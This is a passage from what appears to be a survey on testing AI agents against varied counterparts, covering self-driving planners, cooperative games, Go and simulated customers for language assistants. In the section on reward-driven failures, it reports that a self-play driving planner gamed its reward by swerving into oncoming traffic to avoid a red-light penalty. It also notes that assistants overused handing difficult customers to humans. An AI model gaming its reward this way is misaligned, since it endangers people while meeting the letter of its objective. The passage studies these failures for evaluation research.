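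If a share q of the other players choose stag, stag is worth 4q and hare is worth 2, so stag is better only if more than half of the others choose it. In one scenario, a focal agent joins seven bots that mostly collect hares, so it should notice this and collect hares too.

The table shows average rewards for two versions of OPRE, one trained on each agent's own reward and the other on the average reward of all eight players.

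| Agent | With its training partners | With seven stag players | With seven hare players |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRE, own reward | 29.5 | 34.1 | 26.4 |
| OPRE, group reward | 41.6 | 16.4 | 2.4 |
| Agent trained on the scenario itself | n/a | 65.9 | 54.4 |
| Random actions | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The group-reward agents had the highest training score of any method in this game, but among hare players they did little better than random. Leibo and colleagues conclude that these agents had learned only to cooperate, which left them open to exploitation.

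That doesn't explain why they also did worse among stag players, where cooperation is the right choice. A rule about ties may have contributed. When two stag players meet, both get 4 points, but the one hit by the beam is then out of the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. This gives an agent that learns from its own reward a reason to strike first, while an agent that learns from the group's average has less reason to care which of the two stays in.

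This result does not show that group rewards are generally worse. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite from about 85 scenarios to more than 250 and changed the training set-up. Agents trained on group rewards then did best in the stag hunt, although they still did worse across the suite as a whole.

Both studies also rescale their results so that the worst agent in a scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1, which can be misleading. In a game called Coins, random play loses so many points that every trained agent looks good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of its competent, unfamiliar partners.

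### Eight kinds of traffic

Leibo and colleagues illustrate the need for such tests with a carmaker that does not know whether its cars will make up most of the traffic or only a small part of it. BehaviorBench, which *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* introduced in May 2026, tests driving planners in eight kinds of traffic. Earlier sections described three of them, log replay, IDM and SMART. A fourth, called PPO after its training method, is a neural network that learned by self-play.

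The other four come from a second self-play network, which takes its reward weights as input, so a tester can change the driving style without retraining the network. The aggressive style has a collision weight of 0.2, compared with 3 for the normal and cautious styles. The cautious style must reach its goal at a speed below 5, compared with 20 for normal and 30 for aggressive. The eighth kind of traffic mixes all three styles.

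The benchmark has two sets of 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings. Random1k is a random sample, while Interactive1k contains the scenes with the highest values of

S = λ Σ wᵢ · min(cᵢ/τᵢ, 1).

Each cᵢ measures one sign of interaction in the recorded drive, and τᵢ is the level above which further increases in cᵢ add nothing. The number of vehicles whose paths cross the car's path has the largest weight, 0.3, followed by the time spent within three seconds of a collision, at 0.2. The factor λ is 1 if the car has to turn or change lanes to reach its goal, and 0.5 otherwise.

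A planner scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores

0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × lane alignment + 0.3 × lane centring.

The table shows average scores out of 100 on Interactive1k. The last column is for a hybrid planner that normally uses the rule-based planner PDM-Closed. If all 15 of PDM-Closed's options score zero, the hybrid simulates eight likely actions from the PPO network for one second each and picks the best.

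| Traffic | IDM planner | PDM-Closed | SMART | PPO | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15.1 | 24.0 | 27.7 | 46.7 | 48.5 |
| SMART | 15.7 | 30.4 | 36.2 | 48.5 | 54.1 |
| PPO | 20.5 | 29.1 | 33.3 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| Replay | 12.1 | 20.6 | 37.7 | 38.8 | 41.7 |
| Aggressive | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.9 | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| Normal | 19.2 | 29.6 | 33.2 | 54.1 | 61.1 |
| Cautious | 12.4 | 16.5 | 21.5 | 44.3 | 47.6 |
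| Mixture | 16.4 | 24.6 | 29.5 | 51.5 | 56.7 |

On Random1k, PDM-Closed scores higher than PPO in all eight kinds of traffic, although it completes fewer drives. In IDM traffic, for example, PDM-Closed scores 63.7 and reaches its goal in 67.7% of scenes, while PPO scores 58.8 and reaches its goal in 92.2%. PPO's reward covered only goals, collisions and leaving the road, so PPO drives uncomfortably and keeps poorly to its lane. Someone who cares mostly about arriving safely would rank PPO higher.

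### Reading a cross-play table

A *cross-play table* pairs every policy with every other. IDM, SMART and PPO each appear above both as a planner and as traffic, so their nine scores form a small cross-play table. Each column shows how one planner fares in different traffic, and each row compares planners in the same traffic. The three entries where planner and traffic match show how each policy does among copies of itself.

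PPO scores 59.5 among copies and 11 to 13 points less in the other two kinds of traffic. Part of this drop has nothing to do with familiarity, because the IDM planner also does best in PPO traffic. To allow for easy traffic, a tester can compare each entry with

planner's average + traffic's average − overall average.

Over the nine entries, this gives PPO an expected score of 55.7 among its copies, so it does 3.9 points better than expected. SMART does 4.0 points better than expected among its own copies, and IDM does 1.8 points better. PPO's total score therefore depends no more on familiar traffic than SMART's does.

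The collision rates show PPO's dependence more clearly. The next table gives its results on Interactive1k, in order of collisions.

| Traffic around the PPO planner | At-fault collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Aggressive | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| Mixture | 3.1% | 86.8% |
| Normal | 3.4% | 88.8% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Cautious | 5.9% | 76.0% |
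| Replay | 21.2% | 63.7% |

The PPO planner caused eight times as many collisions in IDM traffic as among copies of itself, and more training did not fix this. In versions of the planner saved at intervals over 100 billion training steps, collisions among copies stayed close to zero, while those in IDM traffic remained about ten times as frequent and showed no steady improvement. The problem was worse for a planner trained with a more detailed reward.

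Aggressive traffic caused PPO much less trouble than cautious traffic. It seems that PPO relies on other cars moving briskly out of its way, as its copies do, and runs into them when they hesitate. IDM cars, which ignore a car approaching from the side, would cause a similar problem. Some of these collisions might not happen with human drivers, who would notice the planner coming. PDM-Closed caused fewer collisions in IDM traffic (1.7%), but it reached only 24.8% of its goals and so had fewer chances to crash.

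These results change how we should interpret earlier successes of self-play. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that reached 99.8% of its goals in 10,000 unseen scenes, with a collision rate of 0.44%. Because the same network drove all the controlled cars, the test shows that it can handle new roads and starting positions, but not that it can handle new drivers. Even among copies of the network, about 9% of the scenes contained at least one failure, which the per-car averages don't show.

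### Failures that come from the reward

Some self-play failures would occur no matter who drove the other cars, because the reward gave no incentive for the right behaviour. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained planners on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and then watched recordings of the planners' mistakes.

In training, a car lost points for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so one planner learned to avoid the penalty by swerving around the line into the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of 110 red-light violations in the CARLA simulator. The other 84% occurred because CARLA, unlike the training reward, also penalises a car that has crossed the line legally but is not fully inside the intersection when the light turns red.

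The reward contained nothing about stopping at stop signs, partly because the map did not distinguish them from yield signs. In 62% of 117 stop-sign violations, the planner had nobody to yield to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place. The remaining 14% were dangerous.

Copies of the same planner can also get along well while ignoring the rules. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between one car on a main road and one on a side road with a yield line, with the same planner driving both. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the yield lines changed the outcome in only one encounter. The copies settled who went first in some way other than the one in the traffic code. A human on the main road would expect to go first, and the planner on the side road might not let them.

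The planner also got into standoffs with CARLA's own vehicles. It would pull out to overtake, meet an oncoming car and brake. The other car would brake too, and neither would do anything to resolve the situation.

### Repairing timeouts

*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) sets out to improve a stronger self-play planner, whose main problem is also standoffs and long waits. The planner had trained for 100 billion steps with the variable reward weights that BehaviorBench uses for its driving styles. On Interactive1k, it timed out in 23.1% of runs and caused a collision in 3.8%. More self-play rarely helps with timeouts, because the planner keeps yielding in the same situations and so gets no experience of what happens when it goes.

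CounterPlay returns to an earlier moment in a failed drive and tries again in a different style. It chooses the moment using the planner's own running estimate of its future reward. If V_max is the highest estimate in the last few seconds and V_f the estimate at the failure, the restart point is the latest saved moment with an estimate of at least

V_max − 0.5(V_max − V_f).

For example, if the estimate peaked at 0.8 and had dropped to 0.2 at the failure, the threshold is 0.5. The retry should start early enough to change the outcome, but not so early that it includes many unrelated decisions.

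From there, the simulator runs the scene once in the original style and once in each of five styles from cautious to aggressive. The other cars can react differently each time. A retry qualifies only if it reaches the goal safely and any other vehicle that crashes or leaves the road also did so at least as early in the original run. The best retry must then succeed again with new random choices. Finally, the planner learns to copy that driving while set to its normal style.

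Wei and colleagues trained CounterPlay for one billion extra steps and compared it with a planner trained for the same number of extra steps by ordinary self-play. Across the eight kinds of traffic, CounterPlay averaged 66.6 on Interactive1k and 75.9 on Random1k, 7.9 and 7.7 points higher than the self-play planner. It completed 45.9% of the Interactive1k runs in which the original planner had timed out, compared with 4.9% for ordinary self-play. Retrying without changing style gained only about one point.

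Much of the benefit could come from driving more assertively. Setting the original planner to its aggressive style raised its Interactive1k score from 58.5 to 69.9, higher than CounterPlay's 66.6 in the normal style. But the aggressive original also caused collisions in 4.4% of runs, compared with 2.6% for CounterPlay. When CounterPlay also drove aggressively, it scored 73.6 and caused collisions in 1.9% of runs. The method therefore seems to teach the planner when to be assertive, as well as making it more assertive overall.

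The check on other vehicles would not detect a planner that exploits their yielding. A retry that forces another car to brake hard still qualifies as long as that car does not crash or leave the road, and BehaviorBench's score does not count the braking either. Wei and colleagues say that what happens to other vehicles around the finished planner still needs to be measured.

### What an average hides

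The average of 66.6 also depends on which traffic the benchmark includes. Self-play networks drive five of the eight kinds, and the original planner's network drives four of those. Adding more such traffic would raise the average of a planner that did well in it, without any change to the planner.

Reporting the lowest score alongside the average helps, but it shows only the result against the worst counterpart the tester thought to include. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, an agent that always plays rock averages zero against three opponents that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. A perfectly unpredictable player also averages zero. An opponent that can learn would soon play paper every time and beat the rock player in every round, but it could gain nothing from the unpredictable player.

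*Exploitability* measures this difference. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it is

E(π) = v − min J(π, μ),

where the minimum runs over all opponents μ, and v is the score that perfect play guarantees. The opponent that achieves the minimum is a best response to π. In rock-paper-scissors v is zero, so the agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1 and the unpredictable player has an exploitability of 0.

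Testers can't check every opponent in a complex game, so they freeze the agent and train an opponent against it. Any weakness the opponent finds is real, but the agent may still have a weakness if the opponent finds none, because training can fail. For example, Leibo and colleagues trained agents directly against the fixed opponents in their scenarios. In one version of a team game called King of the Hill, this training produced a score of about −991, no better than random play, while an agent trained by ordinary self-play scored 628 against the same opponents. Leibo and colleagues suspect that the opponents were too strong for a beginner to learn anything from losing to them.

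### Beating superhuman Go programs

The best-known example of a trained best response comes from the board game Go. In a 2023 paper, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. Their opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

Human amateurs could easily beat the program that defeated KataGo. The program won mainly by leading KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. People could learn this strategy and use it without a computer's help, and it also worked against other strong Go programs.

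KataGo became superhuman by playing an enormous number of games against itself. Testing it against a pool of strong players would have confirmed its strength but not revealed this weakness, because strong players do not normally play this way.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024. They trained KataGo on positions built to resemble the attack, repeatedly trained it against new attackers, and replaced its neural network with one of a different design. Some defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with variations on that attack. A tester who had used only the original attacker could have concluded that the problem was solved, so testers need to train a new best response after each repair.

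### A merge that repeats

Drivers can find a best response to a car they meet every day without using a neural network. Suppose the agent always backs down if the other driver contests the gap. As before, it gets 3 points for going first and 0 for waiting. Against a frozen counterpart that contests 30% of the time, the agent goes first in 70% of meetings and averages 2.1 points.

Suppose the other driver gains 1 point by going first, gets 0 for yielding and loses 10 in a crash. Contesting always earns this driver the point, because the agent always backs down. A driver who learns this might contest 30% of the time in the first week and then close half the remaining gap to 100% each week. The agent would go first in 70% of meetings in the first week, then 35%, 17.5% and 8.75%, and eventually in none. The agent's long-run score, J(π, R∞(π)) in Arora's notation, is zero, compared with 2.1 against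 the frozen counterpart.

If an agent instead holds its course in one contested meeting out of ten, contesting is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 to the other driver, slightly worse than yielding.

| What the agent does when contested | Score with the frozen driver | Long-run score with the learning driver |
|---|---|---|
| Always backs down | 2.1 | 0 |
| Holds its course one time in ten | 1.8 | 3.0 |

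The second agent looks worse against the frozen counterpart because that counterpart keeps contesting and sometimes crashes. The learning driver stops contesting, which reverses the ranking. This does not justify building cars that occasionally refuse to avoid a crash. The long-run score also leaves out crashes that happen while the driver is still learning. A safer policy would have to make contesting unrewarding in some other way, and testing whether it worked would require a counterpart that learns.

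### When the worst counterpart is the wrong test

The learning driver acts in its own interest, while the opponent in the formula for exploitability tries only to lower the agent's score. In Go these aims are the same, but in traffic the counterpart that most reduces the agent's score is a driver who rams it. Testing against that driver is a poor measure of how the agent merges among commuters. If the counterpart's training reward includes its own losses from a crash, it mostly avoids ramming but can still learn that the agent always backs down.

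Cooperative games have a similar problem. In a cooking game that needs two cooks, the worst partner does nothing and every agent paired with it scores zero, so exploitability cannot distinguish a good teammate from a useless one. ConventionPlay also trains partners as best responses, but it trains them to raise the shared score.

A tester can instead look for the partner with whom the agent falls furthest short of what was possible:

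max [J\*(μ) − J(π, μ)],

where J\*(μ) is, as before, the best possible score with partner μ. The idle cook no longer counts against anyone, because the best possible score with that cook is also zero. But the search could still turn up a partner who cooks well only after the agent has walked in a circle three times. An agent that knew this would score highly, while almost every other agent would score zero. Nobody is likely to meet such a cook, so the tester still has to decide which partners are plausible enough to include.

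## Simulated users of language agents

Testers of a customer-service assistant also have to decide which counterparts are plausible. Most customers want the assistant to succeed, but they leave things out, misremember order numbers, change their minds and sometimes give up.

One way to replace human users in a test is to fix their messages in advance, which is the equivalent of log replay. Another is to use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the customer and writes each message after reading the assistant's last reply. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) calls a test static if the assistant's replies have no effect on later turns, and interactive if they change what the assistant finds out later.

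### One retail task

The benchmark τ-bench uses simulated users for 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The assistant has company policies to follow and tools for looking up and changing database records.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the instructions for one retail task. The simulated user, Yusuf Rossi, has just received an order and wants to exchange his mechanical keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and his thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky, full-size keyboard with an RGB backlight, he would rather exchange only the thermostat. The instructions also give his zip code and order number, and describe him as detail-oriented.

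General rules require the simulated user to reveal information gradually and not make things up. It writes each message from its instructions and the conversation so far. It can't see the database, so it learns whether the keyboard is in stock only if the assistant mentions it. When it judges that its goal is met, it sends a signal that ends the conversation. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that this user cannot decide against the goal, so such a test can't measure whether an assistant puts customers off.

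A program then compares the database with the one correct final state. The assistant passes if the two match exactly and its replies contain any information the task asks for. The number of questions Rossi had to answer does not affect the result.

### Where a fixed message stops making sense

Suppose a tester records one run of this task and replays Rossi's messages to a new assistant. In the recording, the first assistant found no suitable keyboard and offered to exchange only the thermostat, and Rossi told it to go ahead. The new assistant also finds no suitable keyboard, but asks whether he would accept one without a backlight. Rossi's recorded reply is to go ahead. The assistant exchanges the keyboard, which leaves the database in the wrong state, so it fails even though it asked a sensible question and followed the answer. A simulated user would probably have said no, because its instructions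 cover this case.

Replay can also hide a fault. If the new assistant fails to ask for the order number, the next recorded message may supply it anyway.

Some testers avoid the mismatch by fixing the whole conversation and scoring only the last reply. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) does this with 452 spoken conversations. The researchers explain that if an assistant's first reply differs even slightly from the recorded one, the later user messages may no longer make sense. With a fixed conversation, the last message always fits, but the assistant has to continue from replies that another model wrote. The test therefore can't show whether the assistant would have asked a better question earlier.

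*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared testing with a simulated user to two shortcuts. On 200 matched cases, assistants passed 36.5% with a simulated user, 35.0% with replayed user messages and 32.5% when only the last reply counted. In one scenario, a beginner's spreadsheet for tracking stock grows, request by request, into a system for a large company. The user finally asks for a schedule to build it all within a couple of months, and the assistant should reject the schedule as unrealistic.

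These averages are close, but many individual results changed. Chen and colleagues took scenarios in which one model had passed and another had failed, each with its own simulated user, and gave each model the user messages from the other's conversation. With the swapped messages, 45.8% of fails became passes and 54.2% of passes became fails. When models received the user messages from their own earlier conversations, only 3.6% of results changed.

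The figure of about half applies only to scenarios on which the two models disagreed. Some of those results might also have changed in a fresh conversation with a simulated user, and the 3.6% does not measure that. Still, a replayed conversation clearly carries some of the first model's success or failure over to the next model.

### Simulated users compared with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (March 2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks. GPT-5.2 was always the assistant in the main comparison.

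Their User-Sim Index averages six scores out of 100:

USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6.

D₁ to D₄ cover the user's style, the way information is spread over the conversation, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is an average of comparisons of the form

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulator's figure and H the figure for people. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 47.6. GPT-4o kept only 1.0% of its messages to three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% for people, which gives 6.7.

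The expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between the assistant's success rates with simulated users and with people, averaged over groups of tasks of similar difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the conversations match people's.

The index was 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared groups of people with one another, and 76.0 for the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1. Newer models did not reliably do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

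GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with people and more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated users that are too cooperative, too uniform in style and not realistically frustrated, which makes the test an "easy mode". In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed fragments such as a bare name and zip code, could not say which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer in full, polite sentences, needed three. The study did not vary these habits one at a time, so it doesn't show how much each adds to the success rate.

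The index is also a poor guide to whether a simulator gives the right success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of 60.3, but its calibration error was 0.081, the same as for people. GPT-5.1 had a higher index, 73.5, but a larger calibration error, 0.172. For testers who want to know how often an assistant will succeed, calibration error matters more than whether the simulated user sounds human.

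The 63.6% excludes human conversations in which a language model judged that participants played their part badly. This may have removed careless customers with whom the assistant would have failed more often, in which case the true gap is wider. The figure also counts only conversations that passed the program's check as successes, but people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. Some people may have missed a mistake in the database, and the program may have rejected some acceptable solutions.

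### Four countries and two dialects

Seshadri and colleagues published a smaller study in January 2026, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was both the assistant and the simulated user. The researchers ran the retail tasks five times with simulated users and chose 18, three for each number of successes from zero to five, so the simulated success rate over the 18 tasks is 50%. They also removed names and personality traits from the instructions.

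The table shows the results for participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in all four countries. The calibration error is in percentage points.

| Participants | Calibration error | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

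Simulated users were the least accurate stand-ins for speakers of African American and Indian English. The Indian participants' overall success rate was close to 50%, so comparing averages would have missed most of this error. Overestimates on some tasks offset underestimates on others, and the error appears only when tasks are separated by difficulty.

Among US participants of all ages, the assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American English. The gap was widest among those aged 55 and over (52.1% versus 33.4%), although that group included only 22 speakers of African American English. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

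On the hardest tasks, where every simulated run had failed, the assistant succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On moderately hard tasks, where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded, it succeeded with 39.0% of them. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that testing with simulated users underestimates assistants' performance on hard tasks and overestimates it on moderately hard ones.

Part of the first result comes from how they sorted the tasks. An assistant with a true success rate of 20% on a task still fails all five runs about a third of the time, so some tasks probably landed in the lowest group by chance. If all true rates were equally likely beforehand, a task with no successes in five runs would have an expected rate of 1/7, or 14%, and a task with three successes 4/7, or 57%. The underestimate on the hardest tasks would then shrink from 31 points to about 17, while the overestimate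 on the moderately hard ones would fall only from 21 points to 18. With only three tasks at each level, both figures are rough.

The choice of simulated user also affects the score. Across all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Two developers who used different simulated users could report scores nine points apart for the same assistant.

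### Doing the assistant's work

A simulated user who supplies every missing detail makes up for an assistant's poor questions, much as an IDM car makes up for another car's poor merge by braking. Suppose one assistant asks Rossi which items he wants to exchange and what he wants instead, while another only asks him to say more. If the simulated user answers both with a full list, the two assistants get the same score, even though a real customer might respond to the second by asking what it wants to know.

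Zhou and colleagues found some evidence of this habit. On 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini playing the customer put 43% of its words into the first two messages, compared with 32% for people. A developer who uses such simulated users to improve an assistant has little reason to make it ask better questions.

The comparison with traffic goes only so far, because users also make mistakes that an IDM car never would. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users:

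| Who caused the failure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| The assistant | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

If a participant forgets to mention the thermostat, the assistant has no way of knowing about it. The failure still counts against the assistant, just as a rear-end collision under log replay counts against a car that did nothing wrong. Driving benchmarks have rules for assigning fault in such collisions, but τ-bench's scoring has none. Fault is less clear in other cases, because the assistant might have prompted the participant to remember by asking whether there was anything else. A lower score with people therefore reflects participants' lapses as well as the assistant's weaknesses.

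Role-play may also add mistakes, because the participants were reading about a keyboard they had never owned, whereas a real customer would know their own.

Simulated users also make mistakes. *UserProxyBench* (2026) finds that the simulated user broke its instructions in nearly a quarter of successful runs on τ-bench tasks. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same kind, screened candidate simulators for errors and separately counted the errors that changed the result. A simulator can lower an assistant's score without being more realistic. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the assistant did worse with four models built to imitate users or people than with actual people, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty following complex instructions.

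All these simulated users are frozen counterparts, because they start every conversation without having learned anything from earlier ones. A real customer who once got a fee waived by complaining may complain sooner next time.

### Building more difficult users

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built simulated users with four kinds of difficult behaviour: asking for services the assistant can't provide, wandering off the subject, losing patience, and sending very short or unfinished messages. The table shows success rates for three models, all now old, on 157 τ-bench tasks.

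| User's behaviour | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-235B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 45.5% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| Unavailable requests | 41.7% | 36.8% | 18.5% |
| Tangents | 39.5% | 32.3% | 14.7% |
| Impatience | 45.1% | 37.6% | 17.8% |
| Incomplete messages | 45.4% | 39.3% | 16.4% |

Tangents from the user hurt performance the most. Impatience made the assistants apologise more, which used up some of the 30 steps they had for each task. GPT-4.1-mini handled impatient users well, but its success rate fell to 33.8% when those users also went off on tangents.

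These users are difficult in manner but still supply everything the assistant needs. Shim and colleagues checked every conversation and reran those in which the user had left out essential information. This makes the comparison fair, because every assistant can in principle succeed, but it also excludes users who never give an essential detail, such as the customer who never mentions the thermostat. The researchers also left out eight tasks in which the right answer was to transfer the customer to a human, because assistants overused that option with difficult users. The table therefore doesn't show how often an assistant gives up on a customer it could have helped.

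They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a separate set of booking tasks, using only successful conversations with cooperative users. It then succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative users but only 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult users to the training data raised success with the latter group to 85.7% without lowering it for cooperative users. The drop after cooperative-only training resembles the result of Fu and colleagues' experiment, in which driving agents trained among IDM cars collided far more often once the traffic stopped yielding.

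Others have tried to make simulated users more realistic by changing their instructions. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people do and showed no more emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

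Seshadri and colleagues' only change was to ask their simulated user to be less polite. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English and 6.2 for Indian participants but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English, so a single prompt may not suit every group. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that combining two simulators that behaved differently came closer to real users than using either alone.

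Retraining a model may produce more realistic simulated users than prompting it. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of search assistants, simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Prompting changed message length and similar statistics, but a classifier could still easily tell simulated users from real ones. Retraining closed the gap between the two and removed an evaluation bias that prompting had not.

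A simulator may match the overall success rate with real users but fail in different conversations. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) therefore also checks whether the same conversations fail with simulated users as with real ones, and for the same reasons. A developer who wants to fix an assistant needs this information more than the average success rate.

### The cost of testing with people

The main argument for simulated users is that testing with people is too slow. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* that a user study takes weeks to plan, recruit for and analyse, while companies may change an assistant weekly or even daily.

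In one study, 40 people shopped with Amazon's assistant Rufus, and language models then simulated those shoppers, using their profiles and the same tasks. When deciding whether to buy, the simulated shoppers matched the people with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. This is less impressive if most people bought something, because a simulated shopper that always bought would also score 0.9 if people did so in 82% of sessions. Only about 2% of the simulated shoppers chose the same product as the person they were imitating.

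Some human testing is still possible despite its cost. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing assistants broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Reusing existing human conversations would save more, but it is less certain to work. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, the ranking of five simulators stayed largely the same. However, the human conversations were still with GPT-5.2, and people might have treated Gemini differently.

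## How to build a test suite that measures responses

Zhou and colleagues' plan for assistants is a broad comparison using simulated users, followed by a smaller one with people. The same plan suits driving. The tester first finds moments when the result depends on what another driver chooses. For each moment, the tester creates a set of runs that start identically and differ only in that driver. Before using a simulated driver, the tester checks that it responds as intended and that a competent agent could cope with it. The tester reserves some of the drivers for the final test and trains one of them specifically against the agent. People then drive a sample of the same encounters.

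### Choosing where to start

Suppose the agent is on the ramp at 10 m/s with 100 metres left, and the driver in the next lane is 12 metres behind at 15 m/s. The agent should merge ahead if the driver slows down, but let the driver pass and merge behind if they don't. This situation belongs in the suite because the right action depends on what the driver does. If the driver were 100 metres behind, the agent could safely merge ahead whatever the driver did.

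A tester can search recordings for such moments by simulating each scene twice, once with a driver who yields and once with one who doesn't, and keeping the scene only if the agent's best action changes. Counting crossing paths and near misses, as *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* does to choose its interactive scenes, takes less computation and can serve as a first filter. But some busy scenes have only one likely outcome. In the Delft merging experiment, some starting positions practically decided who went first, so a different driver would have changed little.

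Some runs should also start much earlier than the critical moment, to test whether the agent avoids hazards. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, distinguish handling a hazard from avoiding it, for example by not lingering in another driver's blind spot. An agent that speeds up to 15 m/s earlier on the ramp might avoid any conflict with the driver behind, but it gets no credit for this if every run starts at 10 m/s.

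Longer runs exposed two problems in the second part of that study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, for about 3,500 simulated laps of a test site. The complete driving system showed assumed deference when it had right of way in a roundabout: it did not slow down for aggressive drivers until they had entered its path, which caused several crashes. It also got stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle edged in at one particular relative position. A short list of fixed starts would probably have missed this second problem, which Autoware's developers later corrected.

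### Five drivers from one start

The tester now runs the merge with five different drivers. The table shows how three agents would score under the payoffs used earlier: 3 for going when the driver yields, −10 for a crash and 0 for waiting. Moving in behind the driver counts as waiting.

| Driver behind | What the driver does | Best possible | Late cut-in | Watchful | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
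| Yields early | Eases off once the agent signals or drifts over | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Yields late | Brakes once the agent starts to cross the line | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Holds course | Stays at 15 m/s | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses | Speeds up to 17 m/s once the agent signals or drifts over | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits | Slows to the agent's speed and stays about 6 metres behind | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The watchful agent signals early and merges only if the gap opens. The probing agent signals and edges onto the line, then merges if the driver slows and moves back if the driver doesn't. All five drivers travel at 15 m/s until the agent signals or moves over, so the agent cannot tell them apart before then.

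IDM traffic includes only the driver who yields late, and in a replayed recording the other driver always moves the same way from a given start. Testing with either one would not reveal that the late cut-in crashes with two of the five drivers.

*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses the same design on nuPlan's difficult scenes. It changes only the model that moves the other vehicles. Either they all drive normally, or up to two of them act against the planner. A scene that the planner fails to complete counts as zero in the average. Dropping it would reward planners for failing in the hardest scenes. Zero is the worst score in nuPlan, but in the merge it is the score for waiting, so an unfinished merge should score below zero.

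### Checking the drivers

To check a driver's reactions, the tester replaces the agent with a car that follows a fixed path. In one run the car signals and stays on the ramp, in another it cuts in, and in a third it edges over the line and moves back. A driver who yields early should ease off as soon as the car signals, and a driver who yields late should brake only once the car starts to cross the line. A driver who holds course should drive the same way in every run. ReactSim-Bench applies a similar check to learned traffic models.

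People can also judge whether a reaction looks plausible. For *ReactDrive*, they compared pairs of generated videos with the same history and the same manoeuvre by the tested car, without knowing which model had made each one. They preferred the other vehicles' responses in *ReactDrive*'s video in 96% of 623 comparisons. A tester could use such comparisons to reject simulated drivers that react oddly, but would still need to check how often the remaining ones yield against data on human drivers.

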